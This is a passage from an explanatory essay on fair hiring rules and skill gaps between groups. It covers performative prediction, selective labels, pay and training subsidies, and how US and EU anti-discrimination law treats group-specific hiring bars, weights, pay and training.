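The theorem shows that suitable weights exist under its assumptions. To find them, Somerstep and colleagues propose an algorithm that compares three shares between the groups after applicants have responded: the share who are qualified, the share the employer hires, and the share who are both. If each share is the same in both groups, the employer has met both goals. The algorithm uses six constraints, two for each share: A's may not exceed D's, and D's may not exceed A's.

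The algorithm attaches a penalty to each constraint and alternates between two steps:

1. It looks for the weights that minimise hiring mistakes plus penalties, taking into account how applicants would respond to those weights.
2. It raises the penalties on the constraints that the new weights violate and lowers the penalties on those they satisfy with room to spare.

If A's qualified share is ten points above D's, the penalty on that gap keeps growing until closing the gap is worth some extra hiring mistakes. The algorithm stops when neither new weights nor new penalties would improve the result by more than a small tolerance. The first step can be very hard, and Somerstep and colleagues assume the employer has some method for solving it.

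Matching three shares is easier than meeting the proof's four conditions, which equalise the whole distribution of scores. The algorithm may therefore find rules the proof doesn't cover, and some might waste less of A's effort.

Somerstep and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated workers with ten skills, all equally useful for the job. Members of A started with an average of 0.5 in each skill and members of D with 0.1, and training cost D two and a half times as much. The theorem does not cover this combination of disadvantages. The algorithm chose its weights using 500 workers and almost eliminated the gaps between the groups in that sample. Some gaps remained when the researchers applied the weights to 500 new workers. They attribute these gaps to sampling error, which in their theory is inversely proportional to the square root of the smaller group's sample size, so halving the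 error takes four times as many people from that group.

These results come from a simulation that used the same equations for the workers' behaviour and the algorithm's predictions of it, so the workers trained exactly as predicted. The simulation tests whether the algorithm can find good weights when its assumptions about behaviour are correct, but not whether those assumptions are correct. The same limit applies to *Simulating Eutopia*, in which a lender that anticipated borrowers' responses did better on every measure than one that did not.

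The six constraints also don't favour a high level of skill over a low one. The algorithm minimises mistakes, and an employer can make fewer mistakes when fewer people are qualified. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) find the same in a lending model, where a fairer rule can also be more accurate than a less fair one once borrowers have responded, but the gain in accuracy may come from a decline in borrowers' ability to repay. An employer that wanted both groups at 68% instead of 59% would have to add that to its objective.

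### What the employer has to know

This problem belongs to performative prediction, the study of predictive models whose use changes the population they make predictions about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. The field's central object is the distribution map, which gives the population that would result from each possible rule.

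A reacting employer settles on a stable rule. An employer can check that a rule is stable by refitting it to the applicants it gets under that rule and seeing whether the rule changes. Checking that a rule is optimal, as an anticipating employer's is, requires knowing what would happen under every other rule.

Group-specific weights require that second kind of knowledge for each group separately. In the four-skill example, the employer must know which skills people can train, what the training costs each group and which skills the job needs. Suppose it believes that D's training cost is 2 when it is 3. With the weights above, members of A still learn public speaking, but members of D improve their instrument skills by only a third. As a result, 56% of D are qualified instead of 59%, and the skill gap returns.

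Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has built a distribution map by deploying real models and recording what people did. They note that doing so could be expensive or even unethical.

Applicants' responses can also take years to settle. Penn and Patty say their proposal differs from this one partly because theirs does not depend on the population gradually changing until the groups no longer differ.

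Applicants also have to know the weights. Members of D train their instrument skills as much as they do because they know that these skills have a weight of 1 for them. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that institutions usually keep their models private, so people see the decisions but not the parameters. To get the intended response, an employer would probably have to publish separate weights for each group.

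### Learning how applicants respond

When the hiring rule is a single bar, the employer could learn how applicants respond by trying several bars. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for this and applies it to Coate and Loury's model. At each bar, the employer knows the return to training and estimates how many people trained. In the running example, a bar of 0.5 gives a return of 0.50, and if 40% of D trains, then 40% of D must have training costs below 0.50. A bar of 0.8 gives a return of 0.32 and leads 26% to train, so 26% must have costs below 0.32. Each bar gives one point, and the method fits a rising curve through the points to predict the response to bars the employer has not tried.

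If the employer knows its error rates, it can calculate the share of applicants who are qualified without seeing who trained. At a bar of 0.5, it hires 45% of D, with a false positive rate of 25% and a true positive rate of 75%. The qualified share of D must therefore be (0.45 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 40%.

Trying several bars would also test the theory. Bars of 0.2 and 0.8 give the same return, so the same share of people should train under both. If many more trained at 0.2, where those who train are nearly sure of a job, applicants would be responding to something other than the return. There were hints of this in the laboratory results.

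Bracale and colleagues' method works for a small number of choices, such as whether to train. They leave the general case to future work. In the four-skill example, people choose how much to train each of two skills, so the employer would have to learn a more complicated response to the hiring rule.

An employer could instead improve its rule by trial and error, without any theory of how people respond. Du, Xie and Dong (2026) propose a careful method in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*. The employer starts with its current weights and changes each one slightly in turn to see how the population reacts. It then tries a larger change in the most promising direction, and keeps that change only if the result is about as good as predicted. This works even if groups respond in different and unknown ways.

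But each step needs data from two more rules than there are weights. With four skills and two groups, there are eight weights, so one adjustment would require data from ten rules. Trying them one after another would take a decade if applicants took a year to respond to each. The method also stops wherever small changes no longer help, which may not be the best rule, and it does not include fairness constraints. In Du and colleagues' experiments, their method needed more data than methods that correctly assumed how applicants would respond, but it kept working when those assumptions were wrong.

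### Performance records only for the people hired

All of these methods need some information about who is qualified, but an employer normally observes performance only for the people it hires. This is called the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly it can mislead an employer that keeps refitting its hiring rule to data from the people it hired.

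A hiring version of their example could have 1,000 applicants who can all do the job, 100 of whom have a degree. The employer first gives the degree some positive weight and hires only those 100. They all perform well, so when the employer refits the rule to their records, it raises the weight on the degree as far as it can. If it could see how the other 900 would have done, it would set that weight to zero. The weight rises even though nobody has changed their behaviour in response to the rule.

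The proposed remedy is to use a range for the share of rejected applicants who are qualified, which the employer cannot see. Suppose 70% of recruits who scored 60 are qualified, and this share can change by at most two percentage points for each point of score. Then between 50% and 90% of rejected applicants who scored 50 are qualified. The employer chooses the rule that does best if the truth is about as unfavourable as these ranges allow. In a simulation of lending, the ranges narrowed to an average width of eight percentage points, and the method came closer than its competitors to the rule that a lender with complete records would choose.

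The method needs an estimate of how quickly the qualified share changes with the score, which an employer that rejects everyone below a bar cannot get from its recruits alone. One of the paper's experiments gets this estimate by accepting a small number of applicants at random. The method also searches for a stable rule, the kind an employer reaches by reacting to applicants, but choosing group-specific weights to equalise skills requires anticipating how applicants will respond.

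Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask what an outsider can conclude from such records without assuming anything about how the employer selected people. They can sometimes construct an alternative rule that is more accurate for both groups and has no larger gap in hiring rates, whatever the missing records would have shown. But they need two further assumptions to identify all the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. Among applicants who look the same on paper, those hired must be no more likely to be qualified than those rejected, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of being hired. A strict cutoff on recorded skills violates the second. Their analysis also treats the population as fixed, so it cannot show how a new rule would change what people learn.

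An employer can fill some of these gaps by randomising. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* notes that this can raise ethical concerns, as when a coin flip decides bail. Paid work samples are easier to defend. If enough randomly chosen rejected applicants took one, the results would show which skills the job needs. The employer would still have to use different weights and wait to learn what applicants would study under them.

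## Changing pay or penalties instead of the hiring rule

In the running example, an employer that can change only its bars cannot get more than 40% of D to train, because no bar gives a return above 0.50 when the wage is fixed. The return is the wage times the gap between the two error rates, so a higher wage raises the return under the same hiring rule.

In their paper on the impossibility results, Penn and Patty let the designer choose this reward. They call it the stakes, meaning how much more a person gains from a favourable decision than from an unfavourable one. Suppose both bars are at 0.5 and the job is worth 1 to members of A and 1.25 to members of D, whose training costs run up to 1.25. D's return is then 0.625, and half of each group trains. The employer hires 375 qualified and 125 unqualified people from each group, so the groups match on skills, hiring rates, error rates and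 predictive value. A is as skilled as before, but the job now pays members of D more than members of A.

### Matching the error rates, then the skills

If the test is less accurate for one group, the designer has to equalise the error rates before adjusting the stakes. In the earlier example, software built from A's CVs passes 75% of A's qualified applicants, 65% of D's, and 25% of the unqualified in both groups. Penn and Patty's method hires by lottery, with one probability for applicants in each group who pass and a lower one for those who fail. It sets the false positive rate at 50% for both groups, which leaves room to adjust the odds whatever the tests are like, and then raises their shared true positive rate as far as the less accurate test allows.

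| | Chance of the job after a pass | Chance after a fail | Qualified hired | Unqualified hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 37% | 77% | 50% |
| Group D | 100% | 33% | 77% | 50% |

The second step sets each group's stakes so that the same share of each group trains. The gap between the error rates is now only 0.27 in both groups. If training costs again run up to 1 in A and 1.25 in D, getting half of each group to train takes rewards of about 1.9 for A and 2.3 for D.

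Such a combination always exists, however much two groups differ in training costs or test accuracy, provided that costs vary continuously and a higher score is always better evidence of qualification (Theorem 1). The resulting rule satisfies equal error rates and equal predictive value. It also satisfies a condition that Penn and Patty call aligned incentives, which requires that at least as many people in each group train as would if the decision gave them no reason to. But it may violate equal stakes, the requirement that the same decision has the same consequences for everyone.

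Penn and Patty add these two conditions because a designer with complete freedom over the stakes could push behaviour in any direction. They have also used "aligned incentives" more loosely, in *Classification algorithms and social outcomes* (2025), to mean that members of different groups have similar reasons to change their behaviour. Rewarding D more would satisfy the newer definition, but a large enough difference in rewards would fail the older one.

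### When the rewards have to differ

Corollary 2 gives the conditions under which a designer can avoid unequal stakes for the two groups. If the groups' training-cost distributions are ordered, meaning they don't cross, equal error rates and equal predictive value always require different rewards. If the distributions cross, the same reward can work for both groups, but incentives stay aligned only if the crossing is at a cost of zero or above.

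Penn and Patty illustrate this with normally distributed costs. Some people have negative costs, so they would train even without a reward. The table shows their three examples, with the rewards calculated for a gap of 0.5 between the error rates.

| Costs in X (mean, standard deviation) | Costs in Y | Train without any reward | Rewards that equalise skills | Train afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
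| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | X 50%, Y 16% | X 0, Y 2 | 50% |
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | X 50%, Y 16% | 4 for both | 84% |
| 0, 2 | −1, 1 | X 50%, Y 84% | −4 for both | 16% |

In the first example, training costs are ordered, with Y's generally higher than X's. Setting X's reward to zero keeps the proof simple, but nobody would take a job with no benefit, so a hiring version needs a positive reward for both groups. If the job is worth 1 to everyone, training is worthwhile for anyone whose cost is below 0.5, which is 69% of X and 31% of Y. For 69% of Y to train, training must be worthwhile at costs up to 1.5, so the job must be worth 3 to members of Y.

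The difference of 2 matters more here than the ratio of three to one. Y's costs are always 1 higher than X's, and each unit of reward adds only 0.5 to the return, so Y always needs 2 more than X. If X got 4, Y would need 6. Less accurate hiring makes the difference bigger. With the gap of 0.27 that the lottery produced, Y would need 3.75 more than X. An employer that wants to keep the difference in rewards small should therefore start by improving its test.

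In the second example, the costs of training vary widely in X, while most of Y faces similar, moderate costs. A reward of 4 is enough to get most of Y to train, and at that reward 84% of each group would do so. Penn and Patty point out that this equality is not a coincidence of the chosen costs, since a small change in either group's costs only slightly moves the point where the two rates are equal. The employer also doesn't have to set the reward at exactly 4 to bring the rates close together, since at 3.5, 81% of X and 77% of Y would train.

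However, the employer has to keep its hiring rule. If it uses the running example's test and loses as much on a bad hire as it gains on a good one, it would want to lower the bar from 0.5 to 0.16 when 84% of applicants are qualified. Most people would then get the job anyway, and at the same reward of 4, only 70% of X and 53% of Y would train in the next round.

The third example requires a negative reward, which leaves people who get the favourable decision worse off than those who don't. Fewer people in both groups then train than would with no reward. This could happen with decisions that people can't refuse, but an applicant would turn the job down, so an employer whose applicants had these costs would need unequal rewards. If the job were worth 1 to members of Y, it would have to be worth 6 to members of X for 93% of each group to train.

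Unequal stakes also give people a reason to wish they belonged to the other group, even when error rates are equal. Patty and Penn showed that equal error rates prevent this wish before the assessment, and equal predictive value prevents it once people know the decision, but only if what people want does not depend on their group. If the job is worth 1 to members of X and 3 to members of Y, a member of X with the same training cost would prefer Y's terms both before and after the decision.

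### What the lottery wastes

Randomising can also give people chances that don't match their risk. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examined the kind of lottery that Hardt and colleagues proposed, using US credit scores. White borrowers with scores of 25 and 49.5 had the same 50% chance of a loan, although the borrower with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white borrower with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Only white borrowers were given the 50% chance, while some Black borrowers had a 97.2% chance that no white borrower had.

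Small and colleagues replace the steps with curves, so that a slightly higher score brings a slightly better chance of being hired while the error rates stay equal. This is fairer to people with similar scores. In the models here, it would not change applicants' decisions to train, because those decisions depend only on the two error rates and the reward.

Penn and Patty's lottery is cruder still, since it gives jobs to half of all unqualified applicants. They offer it as a proof of what is possible, not as a recommendation. The employer in the software example could easily do better by leaving D's results alone and hiring 85% of A's applicants who pass and 5% of those who fail. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 65% and a false positive rate of 25%. The gap between these rates would be 0.40 instead of 0.27, and rewards of 1.25 and about 1.6 would get half of each group to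 train.

Nobody has worked out the best combination of rule and rewards. In their companion paper on optimal rules, Penn and Patty hold the rewards fixed and impose no fairness criterion. They find that the best rule is a single threshold, even if the designer can favour only a limited share of people. If people can also cheat to get a misleading score, the best rule may accept only a middle band of scores, or only those outside it. A bigger reward makes both training and cheating more attractive, so an employer that tripled the reward for one group would give that group the strongest reason to do either.

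### Who would pay

An employer could provide the difference through a higher wage, a signing bonus, or help with childcare or moving costs. The benefit has to depend on being hired, because paying every member of D, hired or not, would leave the return to training unchanged. Paid training after hiring is a doubtful choice because it may replace the training applicants were supposed to do beforehand.

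A penalty for rejection would have the same effect on behaviour as a bonus of the same size for success, because applicants respond only to the difference between the two outcomes. But it would leave applicants worse off. In the running example, a bonus of 0.25 for D's recruits raises the average gain of D's members, after training costs, from 0.35 to 0.47. Charging rejected members of D 0.25 instead would get just as many people to train but lower the average gain to 0.22. Penn and Patty leave open how a designer should choose between rewards and penalties. They mention means-tested benefits and fines scaled to income as cases where institutions already attach different consequences to the same decision.

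If the employer pays the bonus, it gains a reason to avoid hiring from D. Suppose a good hire earns the employer 1 before the bonus and a bad hire loses it 1. With both bars held at 0.5, the bonus eventually brings 75 more good hires and 25 fewer bad ones from every 1,000 members of D. That change is worth 100 to the employer, but the bonus costs it 125. An employer free to change the bars would therefore raise D's.

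| | Bar for D | D qualified | D hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.63 | 37.5% | 32% |
| Employer pays the bonus | 0.69 | 43% | 28% |
| Government pays the bonus | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

If the employer pays for the bonus, D becomes somewhat more skilled but gets fewer jobs than it would without a bonus. If the government pays, the two groups train at the same rate and cost the employer the same to hire, so the employer chooses the same bar for both without regulation.

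The government would have to make sure the money reached the workers. The US Work Opportunity Tax Credit went to employers that hired people from disadvantaged groups and covered up to 40% of first-year wages. It expired at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (2026). *The Limits of Targeted Hiring Subsidies* (Jain, Mommaerts and Weaver, 2026) used linked administrative records from Wisconsin and found no effect on hiring, earnings or retention. Employers worried about the legal risk of asking who was eligible, and the people making hiring decisions had little reason to respond to the credit. According to the Tax Policy Center's *The Soon-To-Expire Work Opportunity Tax Credit Has Not Been Working*, 97% of the benefits were for workers who would have had jobs anyway. The research did not look at training, but a subsidy that leaves the chance of a job and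 the pay unchanged gives applicants no new reason to train.

*Equality and Efficiency* (Lundberg 1989) shows that, in a model of statistical discrimination, forbidding employers to offer different wage schedules to different groups makes the economy more efficient. Employers in that model set group-specific pay in their own interest, whereas Penn and Patty's designer sets it to equalise skills, but an equal-pay rule would prevent both.

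### Paying for the job or for the training

Penn and Patty distinguish changing the stakes from lowering training costs directly, as with a subsidy. They prefer changing the stakes because training costs may be impossible to observe or change. In the running example, either instrument can bring D to 50%, but one costs much more than the other. The table keeps both bars at 0.5 and sets the ordinary value of the job to 1.

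| Help for D | D qualified | Cost per 1,000 members of D | Average gain in D after training costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0 | 0.35 |
| Bonus of 0.25 for each recruit | 50% | 125 | 0.47 |
| Grant of 0.125 for each person who trains | 50% | 63 | 0.41 |
| A fifth of each person's training costs | 50% | 31 | 0.38 |

The bonus is expensive because it also rewards people who don't train. It raises a trained applicant's expected gain by 0.19 and an untrained applicant's by 0.06, and only the difference encourages training. The bonus also leaves D better off on average than A, whose average gain is 0.38. Paying a fifth of D's costs exactly offsets D's extra expense and puts the two groups in the same position.

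The cheaper the instrument, the more its funder has to know. The funder needs only a list of recruits to pay the bonus. The grant requires proof that someone has trained, and a certificate of attendance may not be enough. Sharing the costs requires knowing what each person spent, including effort and lost free time, which receipts don't record. All three also require knowing who belongs to D. Offering to pay a fifth of everybody's costs would widen the gap, raising A to 62.5% and D to 50%.

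A regulator with a different goal might choose neither instrument. In *Valuing Diversity*, Fryer and Loury (2013) ask how to improve a disadvantaged group's position most efficiently in a model where people buy access to opportunities. If policy can depend on group membership, the most efficient policy is to give the group preferential access to those opportunities and no direct help in acquiring skills. This may suit a regulator that cares about jobs, but it is not designed to equalize skills.

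From 2018 to 2023, Canada paid women $3,000 for each of the first two levels of an apprenticeship they completed in trades with few women, while other apprentices got $1,000. Because the money was for training, it resembles the grant in the table more than the bonus. Employment and Social Development Canada's evaluation, *Apprenticeship Grants*, reports that the number of women registering in these trades rose from 2,811 in 2018 to 4,734 in 2022. But the number had already been growing, and the evaluators think the grant probably had little influence on women's choice of trade.

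One reason is that 60% of applicants first heard of the grant after starting their apprenticeship, and only 13% while they were still choosing a trade or career. The grant was also small compared with the value of the job, so tripling it raised the total reward by much less than a factor of three. Over two levels, a woman could get $4,000 more than a man. That is about 5% of the annual earnings of a construction electrician who had received apprenticeship grants, three years after certification.

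The unequal amounts also caused resentment. Among apprentices who were not eligible, 42% disagreed that the grant was fair and 39% agreed. Applicants only had to state that they were female, and in 7 of 38 interviews people said some men had done so to get the money.

In 34 of 40 interviews, people named unwelcoming or hostile workplaces as a major barrier for women. Two interviewees said that money did not make up for this. If harassment makes the same job worth less to women, men and women have unequal stakes in getting it even at equal pay. An employer that stopped the harassment would make those stakes more equal without changing anyone's wage.

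## Whether employers may and should treat groups differently to equalise skills

Using different hiring bars, weights or pay for different groups can in theory close a skill gap, but it makes an applicant's treatment depend on group membership. In the United States this is nearly always unlawful, regardless of its effect on skills. The European Union allows it in a few narrow cases. Both jurisdictions give employers more latitude with training.

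| Instrument | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bars | Unlawful for employment tests since 1991 | Unlawful if a less qualified candidate wins, but an employer may sometimes break ties |
| Separate weights | Almost certainly unlawful | Same limits as separate bars |
| Separate pay | Unlawful | Unlawful, though some benefits such as childcare are possible |
| Training open to all | Lawful | Lawful |
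| Training reserved for one group | Possible under older Supreme Court rulings, but risky now | Possible within limits |

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute, forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts recognise two kinds of violation. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of one of these traits. Disparate impact means applying the same practice to everyone when it excludes one group more than another and the employer has no adequate business reason for it.

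The Supreme Court introduced disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither was closely related to job performance, and both excluded more Black applicants than white ones. The Court ruled against the company although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. It also noted that Black workers had long received an inferior education in segregated schools. In the running example, this corresponds to the state raising D's training costs, and the Court still made the employer justify a requirement that favoured applicants with more schooling. The remedy was to drop the requirement, which gave people access to jobs but did not make anyone more skilled.

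Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. At the first step, federal agencies have traditionally checked whether a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate (the four-fifths rule) and whether the difference is statistically significant.

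An employer that tries to avoid a disparate-impact claim may commit disparate treatment instead. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), 77 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had taken an exam for promotion to lieutenant. The pass rate was 58% for white candidates, 32% for Black candidates and 20% for Hispanic candidates. The city feared a lawsuit and threw out the results. The Court held that this was disparate treatment of the successful candidates, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The ruling still lets employers consider, while designing a test, whether it will give everyone a fair opportunity.

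### What the four-fifths rule misses

The four-fifths rule compares hires at one moment and doesn't account for who trains afterwards. The next table applies it to hiring bars from the running example, where training costs go up to 1 in A and 1.25 in D.

| Bars | A hired | D hired | Lower rate as a share of the higher | A qualified | D qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 for both | 50% | 45% | 90% | 50% | 40% |
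| 0.28 for both | 68% | 65% | 95% | 40% | 32% |
| 0.72 for A, 0.50 for D | 24% | 45% | 53% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.28 for A, 0.50 for D | 68% | 45% | 66% | 40% | 40% |

Both common bars pass, though they leave D less skilled. Both pairs of bars that equalise skills fail, because one hires too few members of A and the other too few members of D. The later steps of a disparate-impact case don't correct for this, since they concern how well the practice serves the employer's needs and whether another practice would serve them equally well.

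### Separate bars, weights and pay

The 1991 Act also forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race norming", in which public employment offices had ranked job seekers only against others of their own race.

This ban stops an employer from lowering D's bar to close a skill gap, but also from raising it because fewer members of D are qualified. The employer described earlier, which reacts to current skills, sets bars of 0.50 for A and 0.63 for D. If it must use one bar and the groups are the same size, it settles at about 0.56, where 49% of A and 40% of D are qualified. D's hiring rate rises from 32% to 39%. The ban therefore narrows the skill gap from 12.5 points to about ten, but the employer cannot use separate bars to close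 the rest.

Separate weights for each group can satisfy a statistical definition of equal treatment without satisfying the legal one. In the earlier example of a laboratory hiring technicians, group-specific weights met every condition that Somerstep and colleagues set for equality of treatment. Yet a member of A whose only strength was operating the instruments would be rejected, while a member of D with the same skills would be hired. The rejected applicant would have a straightforward claim of disparate treatment, and the matching group totals would be no defence. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not excuse a discriminatory test by pointing to balanced promotions overall, because Title VII protects individuals and not just groups.

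The same principle counts against paying D more for the same job. In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), an employer had required women to pay about 15% more than men into the pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but the Court held that Title VII does not allow an employer to treat an individual woman according to it. An employer that paid D's recruits a bonus because training costs D more on average would be making the same kind of generalisation. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 also forbids paying women and men differently for equal work on the basis of sex. Having the government pay the bonus would not avoid the problem, since courts apply their most demanding test to public programmes that allocate money by race, and a somewhat less demanding one to those that allocate it by sex.

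### Training for everyone or for one group

The leading US case on targeted training, United Steelworkers v. Weber (1979), involved a group that faced unusually high barriers to training. Kaiser Aluminum had hired only experienced people for skilled craft jobs at a plant in Louisiana, and craft unions had long kept Black workers from getting that experience. Fewer than 2% of the plant's craft workers were Black, compared with 39% of the local workforce. Kaiser and the union set up a training programme and reserved half the places for Black employees until the Black share of craft workers matched that of the local workforce. Brian Weber, a white employee who had been turned down for the programme, sued and lost. The Court stressed that the plan was temporary, led to no dismissals and left half the places open to white workers.

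In Johnson v. Transportation Agency (1987), the Court allowed a public employer to count sex as one factor in promoting a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75. Neither Johnson nor Weber concerned equalising skills in the long run, but Weber comes close because the employer changed who could become qualified.

An employer can avoid most of the legal risk by basing help on the cause of high training costs instead of on group membership. Suppose training costs run up to 1 for people who live near a college and 1.25 for those who live far away, and that 90% of D but only 10% of A live far away. With a common bar of 0.5, 49% of A and 41% of D train. If the employer keeps the common bar and pays a fifth of the training costs of everyone who lives far away, whatever their group, half of each group trains.

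This works because distance explains the whole gap. A grant for everyone whose costs are high for any reason could widen the gap, just as paying a fifth of everyone's costs would.

Employers can also look for better group-neutral ways of choosing whom to interview. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested two screening algorithms on applications to a large US firm for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. The conventional one picked the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. The exploring one gave extra credit to applicants whose chance was uncertain, so that the firm would learn about kinds of applicants it had rarely interviewed.

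| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

A version of the exploring algorithm that was not given race, ethnicity or gender still selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. Exploration improved both diversity and hiring success compared with the recruiters. But a firm already using the conventional algorithm could argue that exploration was not an equally effective alternative, because fewer interviews led to a hire than with the algorithm it already had. Li and colleagues did not study whether anyone trained more as a result. The return to training in D would rise if qualified people from D became more likely to get an interview and unqualified people did not.

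### Federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the EEOC's way of applying disparate impact is unconstitutional (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026).

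The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only to detect probable intentional discrimination. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and similar requirements would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. A claimant would have to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well at no greater cost.

Its central argument is that if a gap in hires can lead to a lawsuit, employers will watch the racial balance of their hires and adjust decisions to protect themselves. Coate and Loury had a similar worry about rules that count hires, but they were concerned with the effect on skills. The concern about incentives is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of how often employers behave this way. Weaker enforcement also gives an employer that uses a poor test for D less reason to replace it, and the poor test keeps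 D's return to training low.

Other agencies have acted on the opinion. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from its rules in July 2026. These 1978 guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a plan to withdraw its guidance on unintentional discrimination in hiring. The EEOC has also voted to propose that employers no longer report the demographics of their workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Without such data, it would be harder to see whether a gap in hires is growing or shrinking.

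The statute has not changed. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and claims under state law remain possible. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* adds that the DOJ opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling. DirectEmployers (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government extended its approval of the Uniform Guidelines' record-keeping rules until June 2029. A rejected applicant can still bring a disparate-impact case, but can expect little help from the federal government.

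Reserving training places has become legally riskier. At the end of June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) advises them to review any programme, including training, that favours a protected group. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the Weber and Johnson rulings still stand, but the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later decisions may have undermined them. The Office would at most allow race-conscious measures that remedy specific past discrimination.

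Even the travel grant in the example above might face a legal challenge. The Office of Legal Counsel considers a race-neutral measure intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. The authorities it cites include a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case about school admissions, so the courts may not agree. An employer would be safer if it could show that it offered the grant because distance was keeping good applicants away, which in the example would be true of both groups.

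### Four million applications and one vendor

Whether hiring software passes the four-fifths rule can depend on the level at which an auditor compares hiring rates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current workers from random people in its database, and recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5.

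Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Every group's rate was about 90% or more of the highest group's rate, so the vendor as a whole passed the 80% threshold. But 10.6% of individual positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 80% and a statistically significant difference. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and these received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended these applicants at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone through.

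The vendor had tried to remove such disparities from each model before selling it. Bommasani and colleagues think they probably undercount the disparities, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers had no independent measure of who could do the jobs, so they cannot say whether the disparities reflected real differences in qualification or errors by the software. Adverse impact is enough to start an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

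The study did not cover training, but this kind of screening may give applicants in every group less reason to train. A course in the skills a job requires may not change how someone plays a game about risk. The vendor also reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so anyone who improved might have had to wait to show it. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4% from all ten, more than it would have if the decisions had been independent.

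New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit comparing selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Employers must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates. Bommasani and colleagues report that the city's guidance appears to let auditors pool data from many positions and employers, which would have hidden most of what they found. They cite research showing that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers have discretion over whether it covers them.

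State law can require more than publication. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have expressly covered automated hiring systems, including when the discrimination is unintentional. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups. The postcode ban would prohibit the approach of the employer in Zhu's model that ignored group membership but hired only from A's postcodes. These rules can remove gaps caused by inaccurate or biased assessment, but they do not require groups to end up equally skilled.

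### Positive action and high-risk AI in the European Union

EU law allows "positive action" to compensate for disadvantages at work, and the Court of Justice has set its limits mainly in cases about sex. In Kalanke (1995), the Court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In Marschall (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer also had to consider reasons specific to each man. In Abrahamsson (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give university posts to women who were less qualified than male candidates. An employer in the EU may therefore be able to break a tie in D's favour, but it could not require 0.72 of A and 0.50 of D.

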